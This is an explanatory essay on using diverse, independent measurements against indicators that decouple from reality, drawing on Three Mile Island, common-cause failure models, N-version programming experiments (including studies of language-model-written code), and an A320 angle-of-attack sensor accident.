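# Diverse independent measurement as a defence against indicators that come apart from what they measure

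## Why can an indicator fail without showing it, and how would a second measurement help?

Diverse independent measurement means measuring one thing by several unlike methods and comparing the results. Engineers use it in nuclear and chemical plants, and some people who monitor AI systems now use it too. Auditors do something similar when they check a company's ledger against its bank's records. People who run complicated systems need it because they seldom see the facts they care about directly, so they act on a gauge reading, a ledger entry or a test score instead. Such a substitute is usually good enough, but it can go on looking normal after the fact behind it has changed.

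This kind of failure happened at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania, where the Unit 2 reactor partly melted on 28 March 1979. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, describes the sequence in its *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*. At about four in the morning, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped. The turbine and then the reactor shut down automatically, and pressure began to rise in the primary system, the closed circuit of water that cools the core. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure. It should have closed once the pressure fell, but it stuck open. Instruments in the control room showed that the valve was closed while cooling water poured out through it as steam.

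The valve had stuck open once, about a year earlier, and the control room gained an indicator light for it afterwards. The light showed only that a signal to close had been sent to the valve, not whether it had closed. On the morning of the accident, the signal was sent and the light responded to it, but the valve stayed open.

Other readings pointed to a leak. Alarms were sounding, and pressure in the primary system fell so far that the main coolant pumps began to vibrate. The relief valve sat on top of the pressurizer, a tank that controls the primary system's pressure. But the water level in that tank was high, which suggested that there was no leak. The operators worried that the tank would fill completely, so they cut back the emergency cooling water. They also switched off the vibrating pumps. The water level in the reactor vessel dropped and the core overheated.

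The *state* is the fact that a measurement is meant to report, here the position of the valve. The *indicator* is what people use in place of the state, here the light. A *channel* is the complete route from the state to the reading, including the instrument and any software or people along the way. *Decoupling* happens when an indicator stops following its state but still gives normal readings.

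Decoupling is dangerous because the readings still look normal. Somebody will send for a technician if a gauge goes blank or jumps to an impossible value, but a gauge that freezes at a healthy value looks the same as a working one in a healthy plant. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) safety glossary counts a component as failed once it cannot do its job, whether or not anyone needs it at that moment. The glossary adds that a failed backup may go unnoticed until a test, or until the system it backs up fails as well.

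### How an indicator comes apart from its state

The simplest cause is a fault in the channel. A sensor sticks, or a clerk copies yesterday's figure. The valve light also had a faulty channel, though no part of it broke. The fault was in its design, which connected the light to the command sent to the valve instead of to the valve itself. As long as the valve obeyed its commands, nobody could have told that light from a true position indicator by watching it, however long they watched.

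The pressurizer level gauge, by contrast, was accurate. The plant had no instrument for the water level in the reactor vessel, because in normal operation the vessel was always full. As the NRC explains, the staff assumed that a high level in the pressurizer meant that water covered the core. That was a sound inference in normal operation. But with the valve open and the pressure falling, water in the circuit could boil, and the steam could displace water from the vessel while the pressurizer stayed full. Under these conditions a high pressurizer level no longer showed that the core was covered, so recalibrating the gauge would not have helped.

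An indicator can also stop tracking what it measures because someone or something selects or adjusts for good readings. Any person, firm or training process that does this is an *optimiser*. Unit 2 had several in the months before the accident, in a separate case involving leak tests. The plant's rules required a test of the primary system at least every 72 hours. If unexplained leakage exceeded one gallon a minute, the operators had to put the reactor into hot shutdown within 24 hours. The test compared the water going into the system over about an hour with the water the operators detected coming out. After the accident, a control-room operator, Harold Hartman, alleged that he and his colleagues had been falsifying the results.

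*Three Mile Island Nuclear Generating Station Unit 2* (Hayes, 1984) assembled the evidence that the NRC then held. Some operators had added water to the system's make-up tank during a leak test without accounting for it. In an invented example, a leak of 1.5 gallons a minute loses 90 gallons in an hour. If an operator adds 40 gallons without accounting for them, the apparent loss is 50 gallons, or 0.83 gallons a minute, and the test passes. Operators also added hydrogen, which supplies no water but still lowered the apparent leak rate, most of all when added near the end of the hour. In a preliminary review of about 165 tests, NRC staff found ten in which added water had brought the result under the limit and three in which hydrogen had affected it.

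Thirteen of the 165 tests were doctored, but discarding results did more damage. Operators routinely threw away results over the limit, with their supervisors' knowledge, and the official records that NRC staff reviewed contained no failing results. In April 1988 the NRC commissioners accepted the findings of a board that had held 33 days of hearings. The board found that plant staff had discarded at least half of the tests and that many operators had manipulated or falsified results.

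Discarding failed tests can hide a leak even when nobody interferes with the tank. Suppose the true leakage is over the limit, but the test is noisy enough to pass one time in four anyway. Operators who run it eight times have a 90% chance of at least one pass. If they file the pass and discard the rest, the file is worthless as evidence of the true leakage, even though every number in it came from a real test. The operators at Unit 2 believed that they needed one good result every three days, which suited this practice. On one occasion in October 1978 they kept the reactor running through two days without a good result. The written procedure included repeating a failed test, but not ignoring the failure.

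That episode ended with the plant reporting to the NRC that leakage was back within limits on 18 October. Hayes records that the test behind this statement gave 1.2939 gallons a minute, which someone had rounded down to one in a handwritten note. An NRC inspector at first approved such rounding but later reversed the approval.

Economists call this pattern Goodhart's law. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once policymakers rely on it for control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. At Unit 2, a figure below one gallon a minute kept the reactor running, so the figure came to depend on both the condition of the pipes and the persistence of the operators.

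The right fix depends on why the indicator failed. A switch on the valve itself would have fixed the indicator light, and a level instrument in the reactor vessel would have fixed the problem of the misleading pressurizer reading. Failures caused by an optimiser are harder to fix this way, because the optimiser can exploit the new instrument too.

### What another channel adds

A steam boiler is a simpler example of how extra measurements help. Suppose its water must stay below 190 °C and it has only one thermometer. If the thermometer sticks at 180 °C, it will show no sign that it has failed.

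The obvious step is to fit a second thermometer of the same make. The boiler then has *redundancy*, which means more than one channel for the same state. If one thermometer sticks and the water warms, the two readings drift apart, and the operator learns that at least one is wrong, though not which. A single thermometer would not have revealed the fault. This kind of redundancy works well against faults that affect one instrument at a time.

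A second thermometer from the same batch helps much less when the whole batch is faulty than when only one thermometer is. If the factory calibrated both thermometers ten degrees low, both will read 185 °C in water at 195 °C. The operator sees them agree and trusts the wrong reading more, which is worse than having only one thermometer.

A pressure gauge provides a second way to find the temperature. In a closed vessel that holds boiling water and steam together, each temperature corresponds to one pressure, about 11 bar absolute at 185 °C and about 14 bar at 195 °C. Since the thermometers read 185 °C, the gauge should read 11 bar, but it reads 14, which reveals the factory's mistake. This is *diversity*, redundancy in which the channels differ in principle, maker, data source or operator. Nuclear engineers also distinguish between adding more devices and using different ones. The European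 Nuclear Society's glossary entry *Diversity* defines the term as building safety devices on physically or technically different principles, as well as in multiple numbers.

People use diverse channels in the hope that they will be *independent*, but diversity doesn't guarantee independence. Two channels are independent when, given the true state, knowing the error of one doesn't help predict the error of the other. Their readings should still move together, since both follow the water. Suppose the water is known to be at 195 °C and one thermometer reads ten degrees low. That is strong evidence that its twin from the same factory has the same error. It is hardly any evidence of an error in the pressure gauge, unless the gauge and the thermometer have something else in common, such as a display computer or a technician who calibrated both from the same wrong page of the manual. Diversity is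 easy to see, but independence has to be argued for, and even a modest link between errors can remove much of the protection that the extra channel seemed to offer.

Somebody also has to compare the two measurements. The relation between pressure and temperature holds in a reactor's cooling water as it does in a boiler, and during the accident at Three Mile Island that water reached its boiling point. The operators had no specific training in the dangers of this condition and did not recognise what it meant.

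A channel can report a bad state as good, which is a *miss*, or a good state as bad, which is a *false alarm*. A *joint miss* occurs when every channel misses the same bad state, and preventing joint misses is the main reason for having more than one channel. If the operator acts whenever either of two channels gives a warning, misses become rarer but false alarms become more common, because each channel adds its own.

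False alarms waste time, and they can also lead people to dismiss real warnings. According to the board whose findings the NRC accepted, almost nobody in the operations department trusted the computer-calculated results of the leak tests. Joseph Logan, the Unit 2 superintendent from December 1978, told investigators that the plant had no data confirming an unexplained leak. Staff who thought the test gave false alarms could see throwing out a bad result as merely cleaning up the records. Yet Hayes concluded that the primary system did have a leakage problem. A separate measurement that the staff trusted could have shown whether the test was wrong or the pipes were leaking.

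The two badly calibrated thermometers are an example of *common-mode failure*, in which several channels fail together from one shared cause. The IAEA reserves that name for components that fail in the same manner, and uses "common cause failure" for any set of failures with a single origin. Engineers often use the terms interchangeably, and the shared origin is what matters to someone relying on the readings. The agency's examples of shared origins include design and manufacturing deficiencies, maintenance errors, natural phenomena and changes in ambient conditions. *The International Common Cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE) Project* (Chatri, Azhar and colleagues, 2026) describes these failures as rare events that can still significantly affect the availability of a nuclear plant's safety systems. Because they are rare, a single plant may run for years without its operators learning which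 instruments would fail together.

At Three Mile Island, one stuck valve caused a failure of this sort in two indicators that look diverse, a light driven by an electrical command and the water level in a tank. Both led the staff to believe that the reactor was keeping its coolant. The light showed only that the valve had been commanded to close, but the valve had stuck open. The water level stayed high as coolant escaped through the top of the same tank.

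The number of instruments is therefore a poor guide to how much protection they give. It is more useful to ask what they share, which might be a part, a supplier, or an assumption about the world that has always held so far.

Several measurements can also fail together if something is selecting for good readings on all of them. At Unit 2, the same operating staff ran the leak test, had access to the make-up tank and decided which results to keep. If they had run an additional test, it would have given them another number to make acceptable. The plant first documented its trouble with the tests in October 1978, and only because the NRC's resident inspector, Donald Haverkamp, had noticed several failing results on a shift supervisor's desk.

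## How much protection does each extra measurement add?

How much protection an extra channel adds depends on how often it misses the same bad states as the channels already in place. The arithmetic is simplest when the channels' errors are independent, because their joint miss rate is then the product of their separate miss rates (the product rule). Suppose a plant has three leak detectors with independent errors, and each misses 10% of leaks. The second detector misses 10% of the leaks that the first missed, so 1% of all leaks get past both. The third misses 10% of those, which leaves 0.1%.

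By the same rule, six of these mediocre detectors would together miss only one leak in a million. In *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, Littlewood (1996) dismissed such results as "little more than mathematical curiosities", because real components are rarely, if ever, completely independent.

### The floor set by a shared cause

Engineers often correct the product rule with the beta-factor model, which divides each channel's misses into two parts. A fraction β comes from causes that hit every channel at once, such as a faulty calibration standard. The remaining 1 − β arises in each channel separately. If each of three channels misses a fraction p of bad states, their joint miss rate is about

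βp + ((1 − β)p)³

The term βp covers the shared causes, and the cubed term applies the product rule to everything else. With p = 0.1 and β = 0.1, the probability of a joint miss is 1% from shared causes and 0.07% from separate ones. The total of 1.07% is more than ten times the 0.1% that the product rule alone gives. Shared causes produce only a tenth of each detector's misses but 93% of the joint misses.

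| Number of detectors | Joint misses if independent | Joint misses if β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.81% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.07% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 1.01% |

A second detector adds a lot of protection, but a fourth adds almost none. Adding more detectors can't bring the joint miss rate below βp, which is 1% here. Halving β would lower the joint miss rate to about 0.6% with only three detectors.

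Realistic values of β vary widely. Littlewood cites older data that put it between 0.07 and 0.4, which would give the three detectors a joint miss rate of 0.8% to 4%. More recently, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model*, estimate that about 1.1% of motor-driven pump failure events in American nuclear plants disable two pumps together. For a pair of pumps, that fraction plays the role of β. It rises to about 3.5% among failures with environmental causes, such as heat or debris.

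The model also assumes that every shared cause disables all the channels, though a real one might disable only two out of three. According to the NRC's handbook for risk analysts, plant operators have mostly replaced the model with ones that also count partial failures. The handbook still describes the beta factor as useful where data are scarce or a simple approach is enough.

Littlewood questions whether β stays the same as the channels improve. Suppose better maintenance halves each detector's separate misses, from 9% of leaks to 4.5%, but leaves the shared 1% unchanged. Each detector now misses 5.5% of leaks instead of 10%, but the joint miss rate falls only from 1.07% to 1.01%, because β has risen to 0.18. Littlewood found little hard evidence on whether this happens in practice. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* models a related trade-off in software,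 where testing makes each program more reliable but may also make the programs less diverse.

### Averaging readings with correlated errors

A leak detector either catches a leak or misses it, but a thermometer's error is a matter of degree, and people often average several readings to reduce it. Suppose each of n thermometers has an error with variance σ², and any two of the errors have correlation ρ. The variance of the sum contains n terms of σ² and n(n − 1) terms of ρσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

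σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

The part with n underneath shrinks as thermometers are added, but ρσ² stays. An average of m independent readings would have variance σ²/m, so n correlated thermometers are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Statisticians call this the effective number. At ρ = 0.5, three thermometers are worth 1.5 independent ones, ten are worth 1.82 and a hundred are worth 1.98. The effective number approaches 1/ρ, which is 2 here, and never reaches it.

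An ordinary calibration error can produce a correlation of 0.5. Suppose a typical thermometer is off by 2 °C, and half the variance in the errors comes from the reference instrument that a technician used to calibrate all the thermometers. Averaging ten of them reduces the typical error to about 1.5 °C, whereas averaging ten with independent errors would reduce it to 0.6 °C. Even a thousand thermometers calibrated this way would not get it below 1.4 °C. As with the boiler's two badly calibrated thermometers, comparing the readings won't reveal the shared error, because it shifts them all by the same amount.

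In this situation, adding a less accurate instrument can reduce the error more than adding another thermometer. An eleventh thermometer would leave the typical error at about 1.5 °C. A pressure gauge that gives the temperature to within 3 °C is less accurate than any of the thermometers, but if its error is independent of theirs, a suitably weighted average of the gauge and the ten thermometers has a typical error of 1.3 °C, lower than any number of thermometers could achieve.

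In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) studied how to combine estimates whose errors are related. They found that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and that the upper limits on precision "tend to be remarkably low". The same arithmetic applies to thermometers, human forecasters and AI monitors that score the same conduct.

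### Why separately built channels still fail together

The beta-factor model quantifies the effect of shared causes but does not explain where they come from. One obvious shared cause is a faulty reference instrument, which a careful buyer could avoid by choosing two makers who have no contact with each other. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that even this would not usually make the failures independent. Their paper is about programs that separate teams write to the same specification, but the reasoning also applies to leak detectors.

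Of all the detectors a team might have built for the job, a fraction θ(x) would miss a particular leak x. Later writers call θ the difficulty of the case.

If two teams build detectors separately, the chance that both detectors miss leak x is θ(x) × θ(x), so the product rule holds exactly for this one leak.

Nobody knows which leak will come next, though, so the joint miss rate is the average of θ² over all leaks, weighted by how often each occurs. The average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance, so

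joint miss rate = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

Because a variance is never negative, separately built detectors can't do better than the product rule on average, and they match it only if every leak is equally hard to detect. An invented example with two kinds of leak and two separately built camera systems shows the size of the effect.

| Kind of leak | Share of leaks | One camera system misses | Both miss |
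|---|---|---|---|
| On open pipework | 80% | 5% | 0.25% |
| Behind insulation | 20% | 30% | 9% |
| All leaks | 100% | 10% | 2% |

The product rule gives a 1% chance that both camera systems miss a leak, and the variance of θ adds another 1%. Neither system affects the other, but a leak that one system misses was probably hard to detect. The chance that it lies behind insulation rises from 20% to 60%, which raises the other system's chance of missing it from 10% to 20%. The errors are independent given a full description of the leak, but not given only that there is a leak, which is what the operator wants to know about.

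The gap can be much wider when most cases are easy and the failures cluster in a few. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an invented example with five possible demands on a safety program. The first demand comes up 99% of the time, and every program handles it correctly. A randomly chosen program fails on 0.58% of demands, so the product rule predicts that two will fail together on about 0.003%. The true figure is 0.37%, about 110 times higher. Reliable programs can therefore still fail together more often than independent ones would. Eckhardt and Lee measure this dependence by the variance of difficulty across demands, however low the average difficulty.

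Hardware behaves in much the same way. Littlewood describes a similar model by Hughes (1987), in which operating conditions take the place of difficult inputs. If one of two emergency pumps fails to start, conditions are probably harsh, so the other is more likely to fail too. In the worst case, every pump fails in the same 10% of conditions and none fails in the rest, so a second pump adds no protection.

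These results are averages over all the channels that teams might have built. A particular pair may do much better or worse, and the formula can't be used to predict which, since θ is practically impossible to measure for a new system. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, separately written programs failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

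### Choosing methods with different weaknesses

In Eckhardt and Lee's model, both channels come from the same population, so they find the same cases hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, let the channels come from different methods, A and B, each with its own difficulty. The formula becomes

joint miss rate = (mean of θ for A) × (mean of θ for B) + covariance of the two difficulties

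The pair does worse than the product rule predicts when the leaks that are hard for A are also hard for B, which makes the covariance positive. It does better when those leaks tend to be easy for B, because the covariance is then negative. Suppose the plant replaces one of its camera systems with moisture sensors, which work well inside insulation but less well in the open, where water drains away.

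| Kind of leak | Share of leaks | Cameras miss | Moisture sensors miss | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On open pipework | 80% | 5% | 12% | 0.6% |
| Behind insulation | 20% | 30% | 2% | 0.6% |
| All leaks | 100% | 10% | 10% | 0.6% |

Replacing the second camera system with moisture sensors that are no better overall cuts joint misses from 2% to 0.6%. This is below the 1% given by the product rule because the covariance is −0.4 percentage points.

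Mixing methods does not always give the best pair. Microphones that miss 8% of leaks on open pipework and 18% behind insulation also miss 10% overall. Paired with cameras, they jointly miss 1.4%. That is better than two camera systems, but two separately built microphone systems would miss only about 1.2%, because insulation affects microphones less than cameras. Mixing guarantees only that the mixed pair does at least as well as the average of the two unmixed pairs, here 1.6%. Littlewood and colleagues similarly warn that a very different but unreliable method can make a worse partner than a second channel of the good one.

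Littlewood and colleagues saw no way at the time to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application. Littlewood and Miller had calculated a negative correlation from one experiment, but that experiment used deliberately planted errors, and the 2001 review calls the case contrived. Equipment that looks diverse may also share ordinary parts. In the auxiliary feedwater system at the Sequoyah nuclear plant, the motor-driven and turbine-driven pumps had different sources of power but needed the same kind of seal, called packing. The NRC handbook records that the packing failed in both types of pump in 1998.

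### Which readings should raise the alarm?

So far a leak has counted as missed only if every detector missed it, which assumes that the operators act on any single warning. They could instead wait for warnings from two out of three detectors, or from all three. Suppose each detector misses 10% of bad states and gives a false alarm in 5% of good ones.

| Rule for three detectors | Misses if independent | Misses if β = 0.1 | False alarms if independent |
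|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm if any one warns | 0.1% | 1.07% | 14.3% |
| Alarm if two of three warn | 2.8% | 3.3% | 0.7% |
| Alarm only if all three warn | 27.1% | 26% | 0.01% |

If all three must agree, the plant misses more leaks than it would with a single detector, since any one detector can block the alarm. That rule makes sense only where a false alarm does more harm than a miss. Acting on any warning catches nearly every leak, but if only one check in a thousand involves a real leak, it would produce about 142 false alarms for each real leak, compared with about seven under the two-out-of-three rule. Where an alarm shuts down a plant, each false alarm costs money, and restarting the plant carries its own risks.

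Shared causes of failure increase misses most, in proportion, under the rule that would miss least if detectors failed independently. With β = 0.1, misses rise more than tenfold if any one detector can raise the alarm, but by less than a fifth under two-out-of-three voting. *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024) shows the same pattern in its formulas for IEC 61508, an international standard for safety systems. The term for separate failures is about three times larger under two-out-of-three voting than with two channels of which either can act, while the common-cause term is identical. The formulas therefore give the two arrangements nearly the same safety once common causes dominate.

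That equality comes partly from the all-or-nothing assumption. A cause that disables exactly two of three detectors will stop a system that needs a majority to raise an alarm, but not one that needs only a single detector. *Use of the PDS method for railway applications*, from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, therefore adds a correction factor for each voting rule.

Two channels can even be safer than three. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, compares a trio of programs that follows the majority with a pair that triggers a safe shutdown whenever its two programs disagree. Suppose nine out of ten programs are free of faults, and all the faulty ones fail in the same way. The pair needs only one fault-free program, so it is safe 99% of the time. The trio needs two, so it is safe 97% of the time.

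Majority voting also makes errors more likely when a case is so hard that most voters would get it wrong. If 60% of possible detectors would miss some kind of leak, a vote of three detectors misses it 65% of the time, and a very large panel would miss it almost every time. Eckhardt and Lee constructed an example in which the failure rate was lowest with seven programs and rose as more joined the vote. In a milder example, each program failed twice in 10,000 runs. Bringing the vote's failure rate below one in a billion would take five programs if they failed independently, but it took 17 when some inputs were harder than others.

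Diverse detectors can do worse than identical ones under majority voting. Suppose three rare kinds of leak each make up 5% of the total, and each of three detectors misses a different two of these kinds. Each detector misses 10% of leaks, but each rare kind gets past two detectors, so the majority vote misses all three kinds, or 15% of leaks. Three identical detectors would miss only 10%. If any one warning were enough, the diverse detectors would catch every leak. Littlewood and Miller accordingly found no simple rule for the best mix of methods under two-out-of-three voting.

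### Why a clean record proves little

β and the covariance are hard to work out from a design, and a record with no joint misses can only put an upper limit on the true joint miss rate, q. The chance of getting through n bad states without a joint miss is (1 − q)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when q is about 3/n. So after n bad states and no joint misses, one can say with 95% confidence only that q is below about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three.

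For the three leak detectors, a record of 100 leaks with no joint miss puts the joint miss rate below 3%. That is compatible with both the product rule's estimate of 0.1% and the beta-factor model's 1.07%. Even if the higher figure is correct, the plant has a 34% chance of getting through 100 leaks without a joint miss. Supporting the lower figure would take about 3,000 leaks with no joint miss. Years without a leak don't count towards that total, because only a leak tests whether the detectors would miss it.

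Higher confidence requires more testing. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that 99% confidence in a failure rate below one in 1,000 requires about 4,600 demands without a failure, and that a rate below one in 10,000 requires about 46,000. Engineers were able to complete a test of this kind for the software that shuts down the Sizewell B reactor in England because they could give the software test demands instead of waiting for real emergencies.

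The record may also be incomplete. A joint miss sets off no alarm, so it is recorded only if someone discovers the bad state another way. A plant that never checks for joint misses will have none on record, however badly its detectors perform.

Pooling data from many plants helps, but even a whole industry can have too little data. Ma and colleagues count 164 common-cause failure events in the NRC's database for 1997–2001, and only 13 for 2017–2020. The decline is welcome, but it leaves less data to analyse, and Ma and colleagues suggest that analysts may need a new method to produce meaningful estimates.

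## Do dissimilar sensors and separately written programs fail separately?

Plants have too few common-cause failures to measure dependence well. Software is easier to study, because a researcher can run the same program a million times. Engineers also had reason to hope that separately written programs would fail independently. Programs don't corrode or wear out, so two of them should fail together only if their programmers made related mistakes. In N-version programming, several teams write a program to one specification, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority output. By the mid-1980s, pairs of separately written programs already controlled the wing flaps of the Airbus A310 and railway signals around Gothenburg.

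### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested statistically whether separately written programs fail independently. Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program from the same specification. The program uses simulated radar echoes to decide whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. The decision depends on 15 conditions, most of them geometric, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius.

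The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not filter out mistakes the programs had in common. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests. A program counted as failing on an input if any of its 241 outputs differed from the reference program's.

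Six of the programs never failed, the worst was right on 99% of inputs, and the average failure rate was about seven in 10,000. Given each program's failure rate, two or more would have failed on the same input about 127 times if they had failed independently. This happened 1,255 times, and on two inputs eight programs failed at once. The excess was about 100 standard deviations, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence with 99% confidence.

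Having programmers work far apart did not help much. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program also failed on all 323. The Irvine program failed on only 936 inputs in total, so by chance alone the two programs would probably have shared no failures.

Some of these programs failed together because the students who wrote them had made the same mistake. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but not when a computer rounds the numbers. In checking whether three points lie on a straight line, more than one student allowed for an angle of zero but forgot that it could also be 180 degrees. That omission caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program failed on all 37 of the inputs where the second failed. Knight and Leveson blamed gaps in the students' grasp of geometry and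 numerical analysis, not the specification.

Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, also found that some programs with apparently different logical errors failed on the same inputs, so shared mistakes were only part of the explanation. Certain inputs are special cases that cause trouble in several parts of the calculation. This is the uneven difficulty that Eckhardt and Lee had described in theory. A reviewer could therefore compare two programs line by line, find no common mistake, and still be wrong to expect them to fail separately.

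### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, one of the inventors of N-version programming, and three of his former students objected to the experiment. They argued that N-version programming is a disciplined process with strict rules for isolating the teams, and that Knight and Leveson had measured only a "casual programming process" in a classroom. They also thought the problem was too small and 200 acceptance tests were too few. In their own experiment, six teams wrote control software in six programming languages. The teams removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair of these faults was identical.

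Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990) that a count of identical faults does not show how often programs fail together. They could find no published failure rates or test of independence from the six-language experiment. Its specification was 64 pages long and theirs was six, but much of the extra length prescribed algorithms and intermediate results, which left the teams less room to differ. As for quality, their students' programs failed less often than those in any earlier UCLA experiment with published rates. Meanwhile, a NASA-led group that included one of the critics, John Kelly, had collected the same kind of data on 20 programs from four universities and had also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

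The reply is convincing on the narrow question of independence, but it doesn't show that the development process makes no difference. Cai and colleagues later found that better training and stable specifications could greatly reduce the number of coincident failures.

Extra versions did improve reliability in Knight and Leveson's experiment, and the two never claimed otherwise. Taking a majority vote among three of their programs cut the average failure rate from seven in 10,000 to four in 100,000. If the programs had failed independently, the rate would have fallen to about one in a million, so an engineer who relied on the product rule would have predicted a failure rate roughly 40 times too low.

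### Programs written by language models

One practical objection to N-version programming was the cost of paying several teams. Language models have nearly removed that cost, and three studies in 2026 examined whether programs written by these models fail separately.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with the same specification. They asked coding agents, language models that can write and run software, to produce 69 programs, using 23 models and three programming languages. Of these, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. In a million further tests, two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. The 13 programs written in Pascal had 419 joint failures, when about three were expected.

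The most common mistake again involved geometry. To find the smallest circle containing three points, many programs used the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger than necessary. This mistake appeared in programs written by different companies' agents and in different languages.

Majority voting among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Much of that gain came from outvoting one very bad program, whose 10,469 failures account for more than half of the 387 average. Voting helped less against the shared mistake. The worst trios failed on 419 inputs, about as many as an ordinary faulty program.

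*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) is a broader study, covering 224 programming problems and 12 models, though not the largest available. A majority vote among five programs achieved 44% of the improvement expected if their failures were independent, and only 24% when all five came from the same model. Changing the wording of the request made little difference, and changing the programming language made only slightly more. The programs failed together even more on difficult boundary cases, such as inputs of the maximum size. No combination of models was more reliable than the best model alone, which is a reason to test the best single channel before using several.

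Human and machine authors together may offer more diversity than either alone. Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, paired programs so that a pair failed only if both members did. Their human-written programs dated from before language models were in common use. For one of three tasks, they compared pairs whose members failed on average once in 10,000 inputs:

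| Pair | Reduction in failures from pairing |
|---|---|
| Two human-written programs | 168 times |
| Two model-written programs | 3,345 times |
| One of each | 6,342 times |
| Any pair with independent failures | 10,000 times |

In some groups of programs for that task, the mixed pairs failed together less often than independent programs would, because inputs that were hard for people tended to be easy for the models. Littlewood and Miller had shown that such negative covariance was possible, but it would be rash to count on it elsewhere. On another task, at an average failure rate of one in 100,000, mixed pairs cut failures by a factor of 407, far short of the 100,000 that independence would give. Almeida and colleagues also warn that a single remaining fault can largely determine the figures for the most reliable programs.

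### Six kinds of diversity in nuclear plants

When nuclear plants began to replace analogue safety equipment with computers, regulators had to decide how much diversity to require. Wyman and Johnson explain in *Defense Against Common-Mode Failures in Protection System Design* that hardware with a common weakness often fails at different times, which gives staff a chance to notice, whereas identical software in identical systems can fail everywhere at once.

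Preckshot (1994), in *Method for Performing Diversity and Defense-in-Depth Analyses of Reactor Protection Systems*, a report for the NRC, distinguishes six kinds of diversity.

| Kind | What differs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Human | The people who design, install or maintain the equipment | Different technicians calibrate each redundant set of instruments |
| Design | The technical approach to the same problem | A computer and a non-digital circuit can each shut down the reactor |
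| Software | The program and the team that wrote it | Two programs separately work out when to shut down |
| Functional | The physical job that each system does | A system that injects liquid for another purpose also helps with cooling |
| Signal | The quantity that the sensors measure | One channel measures pressure and another counts neutrons |
| Equipment | The hardware | Two computers use different processors |

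Equipment diversity is the easiest kind to buy, but it is also the easiest to overrate, because computers from different makers often contain the same chips. Preckshot notes that two suppliers may even relabel and sell the same circuit board. He cites the 1986 experiment on software diversity but calls the evidence "very sparse".

Signal diversity, which means measuring a different physical quantity, usually protects against more shared failures than using different equipment to measure the same one. Two brands of pressure sensor with no parts in common can still share a blocked pipe or a design weakness, but a neutron detector doesn't use that pipe. In a boiling-water reactor, a sudden rise in pressure collapses steam bubbles in the core, which speeds up the nuclear reaction, so the neutron count can reveal the event even if every pressure sensor misses it. However, somebody has to know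 how the two quantities are related and when that relation stops holding, as it did for the pressurizer level at Three Mile Island.

American rules require designers to use diversity "to the extent practical", but don't set a required amount. *Diversity Strategies for Nuclear Power Plant Instrumentation and Control Systems* (2010), another report for the NRC, includes a method for scoring diversity. The NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), which guides the staff who review digital systems, warns against relying on that score alone because nobody has benchmarked the method.

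The agency also accepts that ordinary design analysis cannot predict how likely these software failures are, so reviewers ask what would happen if one occurred. Under the 1993 policy, if a common-mode failure could disable a safety function, the plant needed a diverse means of performing it. Since 2023, applicants have instead been able to show that other measures would prevent or contain the failure, or that it adds little risk. The control room generally still needs displays and manual controls that the same fault is unlikely to disable.

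### Three airliners

Airliners carry several copies of their most important sensors, and three sets of accidents show different ways in which that protection can fail.

In November 2008, XL Airways Germany was about to return a leased Airbus A320 to its owner. The aircraft had three angle-of-attack sensors, small vanes that swing with the airflow and measure the angle at which the wing meets it. If that angle grows too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. According to the BEA, the French accident investigator, workers rinsed the aircraft with water a few days before the flight without protecting the sensors. Water got inside two of them and froze during the flight, leaving both stuck at almost the same angle.

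The flight computers compared the three readings and rejected the odd one out, which was the only correct one. The crew of flight 888T then slowed the aircraft at low altitude to check that its automatic stall protection worked. The protection did not act because the two frozen sensors showed a safe angle. The aircraft stalled and crashed into the sea off Perpignan, killing all seven people on board.

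Majority voting assumes that faulty sensors will disagree with each other. Sensors that freeze during steady flight can agree, because they all stick at about the angle the aircraft was flying at. Airspeed could have exposed the fault, because an aircraft that slows down in level flight needs a steeper angle to stay up. A constant angle reading while speed falls therefore suggests a fault.

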